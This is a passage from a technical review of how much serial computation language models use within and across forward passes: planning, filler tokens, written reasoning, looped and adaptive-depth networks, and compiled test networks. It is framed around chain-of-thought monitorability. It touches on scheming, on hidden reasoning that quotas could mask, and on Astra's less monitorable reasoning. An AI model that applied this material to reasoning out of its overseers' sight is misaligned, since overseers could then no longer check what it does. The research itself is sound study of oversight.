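| Layer 3 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Layer 2 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| Layer 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 7 |

Both grids have 12 cells, so the network does the same amount of work in each, but the longest chain grows from three layers to nine.

Longer texts take slightly more serial steps because values from more positions have to be added up, and a count of layers leaves this out. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give an upper bound of $4370+8\log_2 T$ steps on the opaque serial depth of Gemma 3 1B for a text of $T$ tokens, so doubling the text adds eight steps to the bound.

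The second grid shows the most depth the model could use. One token from Gemma 3's vocabulary carries at most 18 bits, and it carries none if the model would have written the same token whatever it had computed. If the model always writes dots at positions 3 and 4, no results pass from the last layer back to the first, and the first grid applies.

### Preparing results before they are needed

Training adjusts what a model computes at one position partly to improve its predictions at later positions. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, distinguish two ways an earlier position could come to hold information that is useful later. In pre-caching, the model computes something that doesn't help predict the next token but helps with later ones. In the breadcrumbs explanation, the features that help most with the next token also happen to help with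 later ones. They separate the two with myopic training, which blocks the training signal from later predictions to earlier positions. This training can still produce breadcrumbs, but it doesn't reward pre-caching.

The first experiment used a task that rewards calculating values before they are needed. At each position, the network receives a random number $x_n$ and a signal that determines the correct output. With probability $p$, that output is the sum of $\sin(10x)$ over the previous ten numbers, and otherwise it is $x_n$. A two-layer network can calculate each sine when the number arrives, or calculate all ten at once when it must output the sum.

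With ordinary training, the network learned to calculate the sines in advance. Linear probes could recover the sine of the current number after the first layer and the sines of the previous ten after the second. This happened even at $p=0.01$, when each sine has about a 90% chance of never being needed. At this $p$, the ordinary network's error was 0.096, compared with 1.10 for a myopic network and 1.26 for always answering zero.

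On ordinary text, preparation mattered much less. A 124-million-parameter GPT-2 reached a loss of 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training. A model that could not use earlier positions had a loss of 5.33, so the myopic model kept about 94% of the benefit of context. Wu and colleagues also trained a model that read the ordinary model's stored vectors but had to predict only the next token. Its loss was 3.26, which suggests that preparing for later tokens raised the ordinary model's loss on its current predictions by about 0.02. Carlsmith's estimate for scheming concerns the same kind of competition for computation within a forward pass, but he had to guess its size. The benefit of pre-caching grew with model size in tests of models with up to 2.8 billion parameters.

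In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) add a third explanation. A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so if a feature helps at one position, the model may also compute it at others where it has no use. They also found a larger benefit from pre-caching in small models trained on children's stories, whose loss was 2.53 with ordinary training and 3.29 with myopic training. The myopic models still represented grammar about as well as the ordinary ones.

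Rofin and colleagues removed features from Gemma 2 2B one at a time and compared each removal's effect on the next token with its total effect on later ones. Features that mainly affected later tokens tended to contribute less to a linear readout of upcoming words. The researchers take this as strong evidence that future words can be read from a model's activations because of breadcrumbs, which are features computed to predict the next token that also happen to be useful for later ones. Being able to read a later word at an earlier position therefore doesn't show that the model did extra computation there to prepare for that word.

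How far ahead a model prepares also depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that when models generated text from grammar rules, their computation before the first output related mostly to the next few tokens. When the models had to find a path through a graph, this computation also held considerable information about later steps.

### Planned rhymes

Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic found a clearer example of planning in rhyming poetry. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The "rabbit" features also promoted features for comparisons, which helped produce the word "like" before the rhyme. Suppressing the "rabbit" features changed the words leading up to the rhyme to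 fit "habit" instead.

In a random sample of 25 poems, injecting features for "rabbit" or "green" made the model end its line with the corresponding word 70% of the time. But the researchers found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. They suggest their transcoder may have missed some features, or the model doesn't always plan.

The evidence from open models is mixed. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports signs of planning in 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. It separates forward planning, in which the model represents the rhyme early, from backward planning, in which that representation influences the words leading up to the rhyme. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) found forward planning without backward planning in Qwen3 models. Injecting a new rhyme changed the ending in models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, but the intermediate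 words these models wrote after the injection made the new rhyme no more likely than the original words did.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, could detect the coming rhyme at the line break in three model families, more clearly in larger models, but only Gemma-3-27B depended on that information when writing the rhyme. Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, tested models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters by replacing the entire residual stream at the line break, at every layer, with one from a poem with a different rhyme. This changed the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. When Jacopin instead injected a word's feature at the line break, the next line usually began with that word and the rhyme stayed the same.

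A measure of the computation Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to produce a rhyme should therefore include computation at the line break. These experiments give no reason to include it for the small models.

### Filler tokens

If models can use earlier positions to prepare an answer, extra positions might help even when their tokens are meaningless. In early experiments, models needed special training to benefit. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) reports that Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 gained nothing from filler tokens on common benchmarks. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) reviews work in which small transformers learned to use filler, but only from examples that showed how to split the task into parallel parts. It also describes another group's special pause tokens, which helped when models saw them throughout pretraining but gave mixed results when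 introduced only in fine-tuning.

Many recent models benefit without any such training. In *Recent LLMs Can Use Filler Tokens or Problem Repeats*, Greenblatt (2025) made models answer math problems immediately, with or without a string of numbers such as "1 2 3" after the question. Claude 3 Opus was the earliest model with a measurable gain from filler or from repeating the question. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) ran similar tests on 13 models. The table shows percent accuracy from these two studies and from Brauer and colleagues.

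| Study | Model | Task | No filler | Filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt | Claude Opus 4.5 | Competition math | 45.2 | 51.0 |
| Greenblatt | Gemini 3 Pro | Arithmetic | 53.2 | 31.8 |
| Brauer and colleagues | DeepSeek V3 | Retrieve a fact and add | 54 | 72 |
| Brauer and colleagues | DeepSeek V3 | System of equations | 31 | 61 |
| Brauer and colleagues | Kimi K2.5 | System of equations | 31 | 46 |
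| Baherwani and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | Four-digit multiplication | 71.8 | 81.8 |
| Baherwani and colleagues | Qwen3-235B | Four-digit multiplication | 69.6 | 69.2 |
| Baherwani and colleagues | GPT-5.5 | Four-digit multiplication | 98.5 | 100.0 |

GPT-5.5 has little room to improve on this kind of arithmetic. Gemini 3 Pro's drop seems specific to the counting, since repeating the problem ten times raised its accuracy to 68.3%.

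Brauer and colleagues studied what DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 do at the filler positions. Filler placed before the question didn't help, as expected from the grid, because those positions can't attend to the question. They used the logit lens to find the intermediate values in the systems of equations. Without filler, DeepSeek V3 formed these values in order, from earlier to later layers, at the answer position. With 25 dots, the values appeared in the same layer order but spread across the dots. When the model wrote out its reasoning, each value appeared just before it was written.

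This pattern fits the idea that filler adds width and not depth, although Brauer and colleagues describe the comparison as a visual one on a single task. The extra positions could produce the large gain on chains of equations by making each step more reliable, without increasing the length of the longest chain the model can solve. The chains are short enough for a network of about 60 layers, and the model already solved 31% of them without filler.

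They then tested whether the answer depends on the filler positions. The model answered questions such as "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?" followed by 100 dots. They replaced the keys and values stored at the dots with those from a question that added the same number to a different fact. On average, the other question's answer rose from 96th to 11th among the model's predictions, and the model gave that answer 13% of the time. When a question required two facts, replacing only the 12 positions where the first fact was most readable produced 93% of the effect of replacing all the filler. Replacing the other 41 positions had little effect.

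Filler tokens can improve accuracy without doing any computation on the question. In one test of Qwen3-235B on multiplication, Baherwani and colleagues found that filler tokens still helped when they were prevented from using any earlier text. The filler may have changed how the model distributed its attention. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) found gains of up to 12.4 percentage points on multiple-choice questions, with smaller models tending to benefit more. Greenblatt found almost the opposite on math, where the weakest models gained little or nothing. Filler may therefore help in more than one way.

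Models can also produce the filler themselves. When Brauer and colleagues instructed Kimi K2.5 not to reason in words, it wrote filler in 71% of attempts. In those attempts, 25 dots raised its accuracy on the equations from 28.7% to 39.2%. Each dot started a new forward pass, but a predictable dot carries almost no information back to the first layer, so it adds little or no serial depth.

### Written reasoning

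A chain of thought can add depth because its tokens carry intermediate results. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (Kurtulush, 2026) compared direct answers with written reasoning in three models on five benchmarks. Writing out the reasoning raised accuracy by 54 to 68 percentage points on two sets of math problems. On two sets of mostly factual multiple-choice questions, the gain was 0 to 4.6 points, though the models may have seen some of these questions in training. These results agree with *To CoT or Not to CoT?* (Sprague et al., 2025), which analyzed more than 100 papers and found that written reasoning helps mainly with math and logic.

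Kurtulush also grouped the problems by the number of steps they require. These are the results for Qwen-2.5-32B on GSM8K.

| Calculation steps | Direct answer | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.2% | 97.9% |
| 2–3 | 53.8% | 94.8% |
| 4–6 | 18.0% | 91.5% |
| 7 or more | 7.1% | 92.9% |

The last group has only 14 problems, but accuracy on MATH followed the same pattern. The overall gain from reasoning was also similar on GSM8K problems rewritten with new names and numbers, so memorized answers can't explain the gain.

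Kurtulush acknowledges that written reasoning increases both total computation and the number of serial steps, and that the experiment can't separate the two. Filler helps separate them because it increases total computation without adding serial steps. On Greenblatt's competition problems, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45% with no filler, 51% after counting to 300 and 50% after counting to 3,000. With 12,000 tokens for reasoning, it solved 90.6%. More filler stopped improving accuracy well below the level the model reached with written reasoning. The additional serial steps are a likely reason for the gap, although writing also lets a model store exact results and correct mistakes.

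Reasoning clearly hurt performance in one case, lowering Qwen-2.5-7B's accuracy on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, from 74.4% to 45.7%. The model could write up to 256 tokens even when answering directly, because it had to produce code, so both conditions involved many forward passes. The result shows that explaining a program before writing it can make the program worse, but it is weak evidence about serial depth. Kurtulush doesn't explain the drop.

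### A rule for adding up positions

A better accounting rule is to add up a measure over every position that causally affects the behavior, and to report depth separately. For a behavior $b$,

$$C(b)=\sum_{i\in P(b)}c_i(b).$$

Here $P(b)$ is the set of positions where replacing the model's internal vectors changes the behavior. $c_i(b)$ is the amount of computation at position $i$ that matters for $b$, measured, for example, by the number of active components. $D(b)$ is the length of the longest chain of layers that leads to the behavior, including chains that pass through written tokens if changing those tokens would change the behavior.

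For example, suppose a hypothetical 32-layer model computes a goal at the start of a long task, using 300 components and finishing at layer 20 of one token position. At each of the next 5,000 tokens, the model uses two components to look up the goal and apply it.

| Count | Components |
|---|---|
| At one later token | 2 |
| For the action at one later token, by the rule | 302 |
| For all 5,000 actions together, by the rule | 10,300 |
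| For all 5,000 actions, adding their separate totals | 1,510,000 |
| For a model that works out the goal again at every token | 1,500,000 |

Counting components at only one token makes the goal appear to require almost no computation. Adding the separate totals for each action overstates the computation, because it counts the original 300 components 5,000 times. The model that reuses its goal then appears to do slightly more work than one that works out the goal every time. The sum for a group of actions should therefore count shared work only once.

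Both models have the goal ready at layer 20 and act on it by layer 32, so depth doesn't distinguish them. But the grid limits how the first model can reuse its goal. Later positions can't read a result from layer 20 until layer 21, which leaves at most 12 layers to look up the goal and act on it. The first 20 layers at those positions remain free for the task.

If the model instead reaches the goal by reasoning in 200 written tokens, the goal is available to later positions from the first layer. Each action can then depend on up to 201 × 32 = 6,432 layers of serial computation, only 32 of which are in the action's own forward pass. A model could therefore need very little computation to follow a goal that it reached through a great deal of serial reasoning.

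Finding $P(b)$ in practice would be difficult. A model may copy its goal to many positions, so researchers would have to replace the vectors at groups of positions, as Brauer and colleagues did with the dots. The replacement vectors would come from a similar context in which the model had settled on a different goal. Researchers would also need prompts on which the two goals lead to different actions, because the rule, like ablation, does not count computation that leaves the behavior unchanged.

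## Networks that learn how much computation to spend

Engineers have built some networks to do more computation on some tokens than on others. In these networks, researchers can count the operations used for each token instead of inferring them from activations. The count needs careful interpretation because it depends on the engineers' choices as well as on the text.

### Adaptive computation time

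Alex Graves proposed adaptive computation time (ACT) in 2016 for recurrent networks, which read a text one token at a time and carry a state forward. A network with ACT can repeat its calculation several times on one token before moving to the next. After each step $n$, a small extra layer outputs a halting score $h_n$ between 0 and 1. The network stops at the first step $N$ where the scores add up to nearly 1:

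$$N=\min\Big\{n:\sum_{k=1}^{n}h_k\ge 1-\varepsilon\Big\}.$$

The last step's weight is the remainder, $R=1-\sum_{k<N}h_k$, instead of its own score, so the weights add up to 1. The output is the weighted average of the states after each step. If the scores are 0.1, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, the network stops after four steps, with weights of 0.1, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.2.

Training minimizes the prediction error plus a penalty $\tau(N+R)$. Graves called $N+R$ the ponder cost, and in this example it is 4.2. Because $N$ changes in whole steps, it gives no useful gradient, so training reduces the cost by shrinking the remainder $R$. This raises the earlier scores until they reach the limit one step sooner.

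Graves found that, on text, the network took more steps at spaces between words and at the ends of sentences, where the next character is harder to predict. The extra steps did not improve its predictions much.

### PonderNet

PonderNet, which Banino and colleagues introduced in 2021, makes stopping a matter of probability. After step $t$, a layer called the halting head outputs $\lambda_t$, the probability that the token stops there if it hasn't stopped already. The probability of stopping at exactly step $t$ is

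$$p_t=\lambda_t\prod_{u<t}(1-\lambda_u).$$

If $\lambda_1$ is 0.2 and $\lambda_2$ is 0.5, the token has a 20% chance of stopping at the first step and a 40% chance of stopping at the second.

Wu, Heo and Tan (2026), in *Do Halting Heads Really Save Compute in Looped Language Models?*, write PonderNet's training loss as

$$\sum_t p_t\,\text{loss}_t+\beta\,\text{KL}(p\,\|\,p_G),$$

where $\text{loss}_t$ is the prediction error if the token stops at step $t$. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the stopping probabilities and a fixed prior $p_G$, multiplied by a weight $\beta$. The prior is geometric, which means that each step has a constant fraction of the probability of the step before. In the experiments at Apple that Wu and colleagues report, the fraction is three quarters and the maximum is eight steps. The prior therefore gives about 28% to the first step and 4%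 to the eighth, with a mean of 3.1.

This penalty discourages long computation, but it also discourages putting all the probability on a single stopping step. A token that stops at the eighth step with probability 1 adds $3.3\beta$ to the loss, and one that stops at the first step with probability 1 still adds $1.3\beta$.

*Adaptive Loops and Memory in Transformers* (2026) applies PonderNet's method to each block of a transformer separately. Each block can run several times, so a token might go through one block once and another four times.

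### Early exits

An early-exit network can make its prediction at any of several layers. It stops at the first layer where the prediction passes a test of confidence,

$$\ell^*=\min\{\ell: c_\ell\ge\theta\},$$

where $c_\ell$ might be the gap between the probabilities of the two likeliest tokens. Suppose these probabilities are 0.6 and 0.3 at layer 8, and 0.9 and 0.05 at layer 12. With a threshold $\theta$ of 0.8, the token exits at layer 12. Training usually scores the predictions at every exit, so the network learns to keep its intermediate vectors in a form that the output map can read. The logit lens can't rely on this in an ordinary model.

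The exit layer resembles settling depth, but the network must select it before running the later layers. A token can therefore exit at layer 12 even if layer 30 would have changed the prediction.

### Mixture-of-depths

In the mixture-of-depths networks of Raposo and colleagues, a block accepts only a fixed number of tokens, $k$. A router multiplies each token's vector $h_i$ by learned weights to get a score $r_i$. The $k$ tokens with the highest scores go through the block, and the rest go around it:

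$$h_i'=\begin{cases}h_i+r_i\,F_i & \text{if } r_i \text{ is among the } k \text{ highest}\\ h_i & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Here $F_i$ is the block's output for token $i$, computed from only the chosen tokens. Multiplying it by $r_i$ gives the router a gradient to learn from. If the quota is one token in eight, 125 tokens of a 1,000-token text go through the block.

The total amount of arithmetic depends only on the length of the text, so the network is easy to run efficiently and is still fixed-compute over a whole text, even though its tokens receive different shares. The rule causes a problem when the model generates text, because a token's rank depends on later tokens that don't exist yet. Raposo and colleagues therefore trained the model to predict from each token alone whether it would be chosen.

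### Looped transformers

A looped transformer runs the same block of layers repeatedly. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) uses the update

$$H^{(t)}=\text{Block}\big(H^{(t-1)}+H^{(0)}\big),\qquad t=1,\dots,K,$$

where $H^{(t)}$ holds the vectors at all positions after $t$ loops and $H^{(0)}$ holds the token embeddings. Adding the embeddings each time keeps the original text available. A four-layer block that runs ten times has the depth of 40 layers but the weights of four.

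Looping alone doesn't make a network adaptive. If $K$ is always ten, every token receives the same computation, as in a standard transformer. Some recent models let the number vary:

- Ouro, which Zhu and colleagues released in 2025, has a halting head. Wu and colleagues explain that its developers first trained the whole model with PonderNet's loss and a uniform prior, which favors no particular number of loops. They then trained the head alone, using the amount by which each loop had actually reduced the loss. The released code stops a token when its stopping probabilities add up to a threshold, as ACT does.
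- Mixture-of-Recursions, which Bae and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses routers with a fixed budget. In one version, each loop accepts only some of the tokens that went through the loop before. If three loops accept all the tokens, two thirds and one third, the average is exactly two loops per token, whatever the text.
- Geiping and colleagues (2025) use no trained head. Their model stops working on a token when its prediction hardly changes from one loop to the next.

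### One token with three different depths

ACT and PonderNet require a rule for turning halting scores into a decision to stop, and the choice of rule can greatly change the measured depth. Wu and colleagues give an illustrative token with a 33% probability of stopping after the first loop, 15% after the second, and so on, with 18% left for the eighth and last. The average is 3.7 loops. Under a common rule, which stops when the running total reaches 90%, the token runs all eight loops because the total is only 82% after seven. With a threshold of 30%, it would stop after one.

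They trained looped models with 140 million to 1.3 billion parameters to see how often this happens. Some used PonderNet's loss, which scores the prediction after every loop. Others used a mixture loss, which averages the states from all eight loops, weighted by their stopping probabilities, and scores only the prediction from that average. The table shows the average number of loops for the models with 370 million parameters.

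| Training loss | Stopping threshold | Predicted by the head | Actually run | Run in a batch of 32 texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture | 90% | 3.74 | 7.76 | 8.0 |
| PonderNet's | 30% | 4.07 | 2.83 | 4.40 |

The mixture model appears to need fewer than four loops but runs nearly all eight. Its stopping probabilities show how much each state contributes to the average, not when a usable answer is ready. When the researchers made the model predict from a single state, its error rose by about 0.2 bits per byte of text, compared with a gap of 0.24 between their smallest and largest models.

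The last column is higher because a batch keeps running until all its tokens have stopped. The loops a token spends waiting add to the compute needed to run the model but don't change that token's prediction, so the number of loops up to its stopping point is the better measure of how much computation it used.

### Whether chosen depth follows difficulty

A model whose halting head gives more loops to the tokens that benefit most should predict better than one that divides the same total evenly among tokens. Wu and colleagues compared the PonderNet-style model with a model that had no halting head and had learned to work with varying numbers of loops. At an average of 2.83 loops, the model with the head was better by 0.022 bits per byte, well beyond the noise.

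This is weak evidence that the head chose the right tokens, because the two models also differed in training. For example, the training signal passed back through all eight loops in the model with the head but only four in the other. The model with the head also did no better than one trained to run about three loops on every token, so its advantage could come from being trained to stop early.

A good choice of how many loops to run could also have improved predictions only slightly. At 140 million parameters, a model trained to run three loops was about 0.02 bits per byte worse than one trained to run eight. These were small models predicting ordinary text, so the result may not hold for tasks that need many steps in a row.

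Other results are no more encouraging. *Retrofitting Recurrent Depth into a Pretrained Language Model* (2026) distinguishes whether extra loops are useful from whether a model can choose the right number. Its main results use loop counts set by the researchers, and a test of the learned selector alone was negative. Wu and colleagues report that AdaPonderLM, another looped model with learned halting, used about a tenth fewer loops at similar accuracy.

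Geiping and colleagues found large differences between subjects. On a multiple-choice test of knowledge, their model took 3.5 more loops on average for questions about moral scenarios than for high-school mathematics. If the number of loops measured how much reasoning a question needs, we would probably expect the opposite, because deleting layers from ordinary models hurts mathematics most. A prediction can also take longer to stop changing because the model is uncertain between answers.

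### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is the best-known commercial model reported to use a loop. The Information first reported the loop at the start of September 2026, in *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns*. Hashim (2026) writes in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that an anonymous source with knowledge of Astra's development said the model used recurrent depth, another name for looping. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step* that the technique applies to only part of the architecture.

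Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, responded that the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He did not deny that the model used recurrence, and Hashim got no further detail from the company. According to Kahn, Pachocki said OpenAI would share more about the architecture later.

OpenAI does not appear to have disclosed how many loops Astra runs or whether the number varies by token. The data and training section of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) doesn't mention loops. In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reported that some architecture changes improve a model's ability to reason without a chain of thought. On December 5, draganover's LessWrong post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026) still described Astra as "reportedly" a looped transformer.

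Pachocki's figure is hard to convert into layers because OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 left out the architecture. The figure is also consistent with either a fixed or a variable number of loops. Sheffield and colleagues point out that a looped model need not be unusually deep, since running 60 layers twice gives the same depth as an ordinary 120-layer model. They consider it unclear why Astra's chain of thought became less monitorable, though they think the public evidence is consistent with greater depth being a significant part of the cause.

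If Astra runs every token through the same number of loops, it is a fixed-compute network in this respect, and the loop count can't be used to tell which behaviors use more computation. If the number varies, OpenAI could record it for every token the model writes.

### Penalties

Even a perfectly recorded number of loops would partly depend on the penalty for each loop. Suppose a network used the number of loops that minimizes its prediction error plus a fixed penalty per loop. The errors below are invented and measured in bits.

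| Next token | 1 loop | 2 loops | 3 loops | 4 loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "York" after "New" | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| A digit of a product | 3.3 | 2.0 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| A digit of a random serial number | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

With a penalty of 0.2 bits per loop, the network should use four loops on the product. It should use three at 0.7, two at 1.2, and one at 1.5. The best number of loops changes with the penalty even though the arithmetic is the same. The serial number should get one loop at any of these penalties, although after one loop it is as hard to predict as the product. The chosen number of loops therefore reflects how much extra computation helps more than how difficult the token is.

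Wu and colleagues found that PonderNet's loss worked well in their models only when the prior had enough weight to change how the halting heads distributed stopping probability across loops. The prior's mean was 3.1 loops, and the heads in those models predicted averages of 4.0 to 4.3 loops. A different prior would probably have given different averages for the same text.

Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing behaviors within one network, where the penalty is the same for all of them. They could also train several copies with different penalties and check whether the behaviors rank in the same order by number of loops, though the absolute number would still mean little.

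### Quotas

A quota makes a token's computation depend on the other tokens in the text, so the same digit of the same sum could pass through twice as many blocks in a shopping list as in an algebra textbook. Suppose a mixture-of-depths block processes two tokens out of every eight and the rest skip it. If one token is a difficult calculation and the other seven are easy words, the block processes the calculation and one of the words. If all eight tokens belong to difficult calculations, six of them skip the block.

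A quota also prevents total computation from rising. If a model did additional hidden reasoning at some tokens, the router would have to send fewer of the others through the same blocks, so the total would be the same as in a model without the hidden reasoning. A researcher would have to look for evidence in changes to which tokens the routers choose, and those changes could have many other causes.

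### Loops that change little

A token can go through many loops that do little. In *Adaptive Loops and Memory in Transformers*, each repeat of a block has a trainable scale that starts so low that the repeat leaves the vector almost unchanged. The network has to learn to make the loop useful, and a count of loops can't show whether it did. Wu and colleagues trained their halting models with a small penalty on changes between successive states, which favored later loops that did less.

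Forcing the network to stop sooner is a better test of how much computation an answer needs than counting the loops it chooses to run. If a halting head chooses six loops for an arithmetic question but the network gives the same answer after two, the other four were not necessary for that answer. This resembles deleting layers from an ordinary model, but the result can be easier to interpret if the looped model was trained with varying numbers of loops, because it has already been stopped at different points during training.

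The extra loops might still help later tokens, which can attend to the keys and values computed in them. Wu and colleagues tested this with the 370-million-parameter model and found that later tokens did need keys and values at those loops, but copies worked almost as well as newly computed ones. When later tokens had nothing to attend to at the loops a stopped token had skipped, the model's lead of 0.022 bits per byte became a deficit of 0.035. Filling the gaps with the stopped token's last keys and values restored the lead to 0.020.

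### From adaptive networks to fixed ones

Most language models have no halting head, so how useful these measurements are depends partly on whether they transfer to ordinary networks. One obstacle is that halting changes the computation being measured. *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers* (2026) points out that the halting mechanism determines which loops receive a training signal, and so shapes the states the network later uses to select an exit. A network trained to have an answer ready after three loops may solve a problem differently from one trained to answer only at the end.

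Looped models also share weights between layers. Results from Sesodia and colleagues on looped models, and from Csordás and colleagues on MoEUT, suggest that this sharing changes how a network spreads a calculation over its depth.

Training also doesn't reward a fixed-compute network for finishing early, so it can spread a calculation over 60 layers even if an adaptive network completes it in 20. If an adaptive network reliably answers a set of questions after three loops of four layers, the questions need at most 12 layers, plus any that run before and after the loops. A fixed-compute network could still use many more layers on the same questions, and the order of the questions by layers used could differ from the adaptive network's.

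## Whether the measures agree

Different measures can give different depths for the same computation, even when every step is known. A toy network with six layers shows this. It takes one of 400 towns as a one-hot vector and outputs which of ten languages is spoken there. The towns belong to 40 countries, and several countries share each language.

- Layer 2 looks up the town's country and writes it to the residual stream.
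- Layer 4 looks up the country's language and gives it a score of 2.
- Layers 5 and 6 each double that score, first to 4 and then to 8.
- Layers 1 and 3 add nothing, and the other nine languages keep a score of 0.

The softmax gives a language with score $s$ a probability of $e^s/(e^s+9)$. The right language therefore has a probability of 0.10 up to layer 3, 0.45 at layer 4, 0.86 at layer 5 and 0.997 at layer 6.

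### One network, many depths

A linear probe for the language is perfectly accurate at layer 0 on the towns in its training data, because its matrix can store a language for each of them. On unseen towns from the same countries, it first succeeds at layer 2, where it can read the country. It has learned which language goes with each country, so it does the network's second lookup itself. On towns from countries left out of its training data, it first succeeds at layer 4, where the network writes the language.

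The Jensen–Shannon divergence from the final prediction is 0.74 bits up to layer 3, 0.34 at layer 4 and 0.07 at layer 5. With a threshold of 0.5, which Chen and colleagues use for the deep-thinking ratio, the prediction settles at layer 4. They also tried thresholds of 0.25 and 0.75. Here, 0.25 gives layer 5 and 0.75 gives layer 1, where all ten languages still have the same probability.

Deleting layer 2 or layer 4 reduces the network to guessing. With layers 5 and 6 both deleted, it still ranks the right language first, so it needs two layers to get the answer right. But it then gives that language a probability of only 0.45, so sampling its output would produce a wrong answer more than half the time. Keeping the probability above 0.9 takes four layers, because deleting either layer 5 or layer 6 lowers it to 0.86.

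In an attribution graph with per-layer dictionaries, the longest path has five edges. It runs from the town to the country, through a language feature in each of layers 4, 5 and 6, and then to the output. Some of the influence skips layer 5, layer 6 or both, so there are four paths including this one, with 3, 4, 4 and 5 edges. Each carries a quarter of the influence, so the mean length is 4. A cross-layer dictionary can replace the three language features with one that writes to all three layers, leaving a single path of three edges.

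| Measure | Result | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Probe tested on the training towns | Layer 0 | One matrix can store the answers for these towns |
| Probe tested on unseen towns | Layer 2 | The network has computed something that determines the language |
| Probe tested on unseen countries | Layer 4 | The network has represented the language itself |
| Settling depth, threshold 0.5 | Layer 4 | The prediction roughly resembles the final one |
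| Settling depth, threshold 0.25 | Layer 5 | The prediction closely resembles the final one |
| Ablation, right answer ranked first | 2 layers | The network needs these layers to choose the answer |
| Ablation, probability above 0.9 | 4 layers | The network needs these layers to be confident |
| Longest path, per-layer dictionaries | 5 edges | Repeated strengthening counts as separate steps |
| Longest path, cross-layer dictionaries | 3 edges | Repeated strengthening counts as one step |

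Most of these results are correct, but they describe different things. The available depth is six layers. The network uses two layers to find the answer and two more to strengthen it. The needed depth for these 400 towns is zero, since the output map could store the whole table, and the probe's success at layer 0 proves this. The layer 0 result would be wrong only if it were taken as the depth the network uses. The exception is the result for settling at layer 1, which reflects only a loose threshold.

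The depth score of Csordás and colleagues is not in the table because it normally measures effects on later tokens, and this network has only one token. If we instead define a layer's importance as how much the probability of the right answer drops when that layer is removed, the score is 3.3, although no computation happens at layer 3.

Real models show a similar spread, as Hu and colleagues found with their three definitions of effective depth.

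### Transformers compiled from programs

Researchers can also build larger networks with known algorithms by converting a program into weights. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) introduced a compiler that does this for programs in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to parts of a transformer. The compiler turns operations that act on each position separately into MLPs, and operations that move information between positions into attention heads. It chooses a layer for each operation based on the longest chain of dependencies from the input to that operation, then tries to merge layers whose operations can run in parallel. The resulting network is correct but sometimes deeper than necessary.

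One example program calculates what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter "x". The compiled network has four parts, in this order: attention, MLP, attention, MLP. The first MLP marks every "x", and the second attention part averages the marks. The other two parts do nothing and are there only because a transformer alternates between attention and MLPs. A good ablation method should show that the network needs two of its four parts. The network compiled from a program that sorts numbers uses the first three parts but not the last.

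The letter-counting network is also a hard test for probes. Lindner and colleagues point out that the mark for "x" contains essentially the same information as the input embedding. A linear probe could therefore read the mark at layer 0, before the first MLP writes it. Testing on unseen tokens would not fix this, because only one token is an "x".

Researchers can also use compiled networks to test whether a measure detects differences that don't show in the output. *Same Function, Different Mechanism* (2026) compiles two programs that detect an "a" followed by a "b". One uses a single joint rule, while the other checks separately whether the previous letter is "a" and the current letter is "b", then combines the results. The two networks give the same output at all 98 positions in the 30 possible sequences of one to four letters. If a measure of used computation gives them different values,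 researchers can check the difference against the programs.

The main weakness of compiled networks is that they look very little like trained ones. Most of their weights are zero, and every variable has its own part of the residual stream, so there is no superposition. Lindner and colleagues tried to make them more realistic by training a matrix that compresses the residual stream. The letter-counting network still worked well with 6 dimensions instead of 14. The compressed sorting network was almost perfectly accurate, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the original ones. It apparently stored each token's target position as a single number instead of a one-hot vector, so the original program no longer exactly described what the network did.

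In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) instead train new networks, each to follow a known program. They assign each step of the program to a part of the network, then copy that part's activation from one input into a run on another. Training rewards the network if its output changes as the program's would. It also penalizes any change in output when they copy activations into a part with no assigned step, which stops the network from doing part of the computation there. Of the 86 networks in the collection, 59 are based on programs from *TracrBench* (Thurnherr and Scheurer, 2024), a set of 121 programs with their compiled weights.

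On 16 of these networks, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues compared methods for finding circuits. ACDC, which removes connections one at a time, did clearly better than a method that learns which nodes to keep. A fast method that estimates each connection's effect from gradients did poorly, but a version that averages gradients over many intermediate activations was competitive with ACDC. A count of circuit parts can therefore be wrong because of the search method, even when the circuit is well defined. The comparison scored only whether each method found the right parts, so it doesn't calibrate settling depth or path length.

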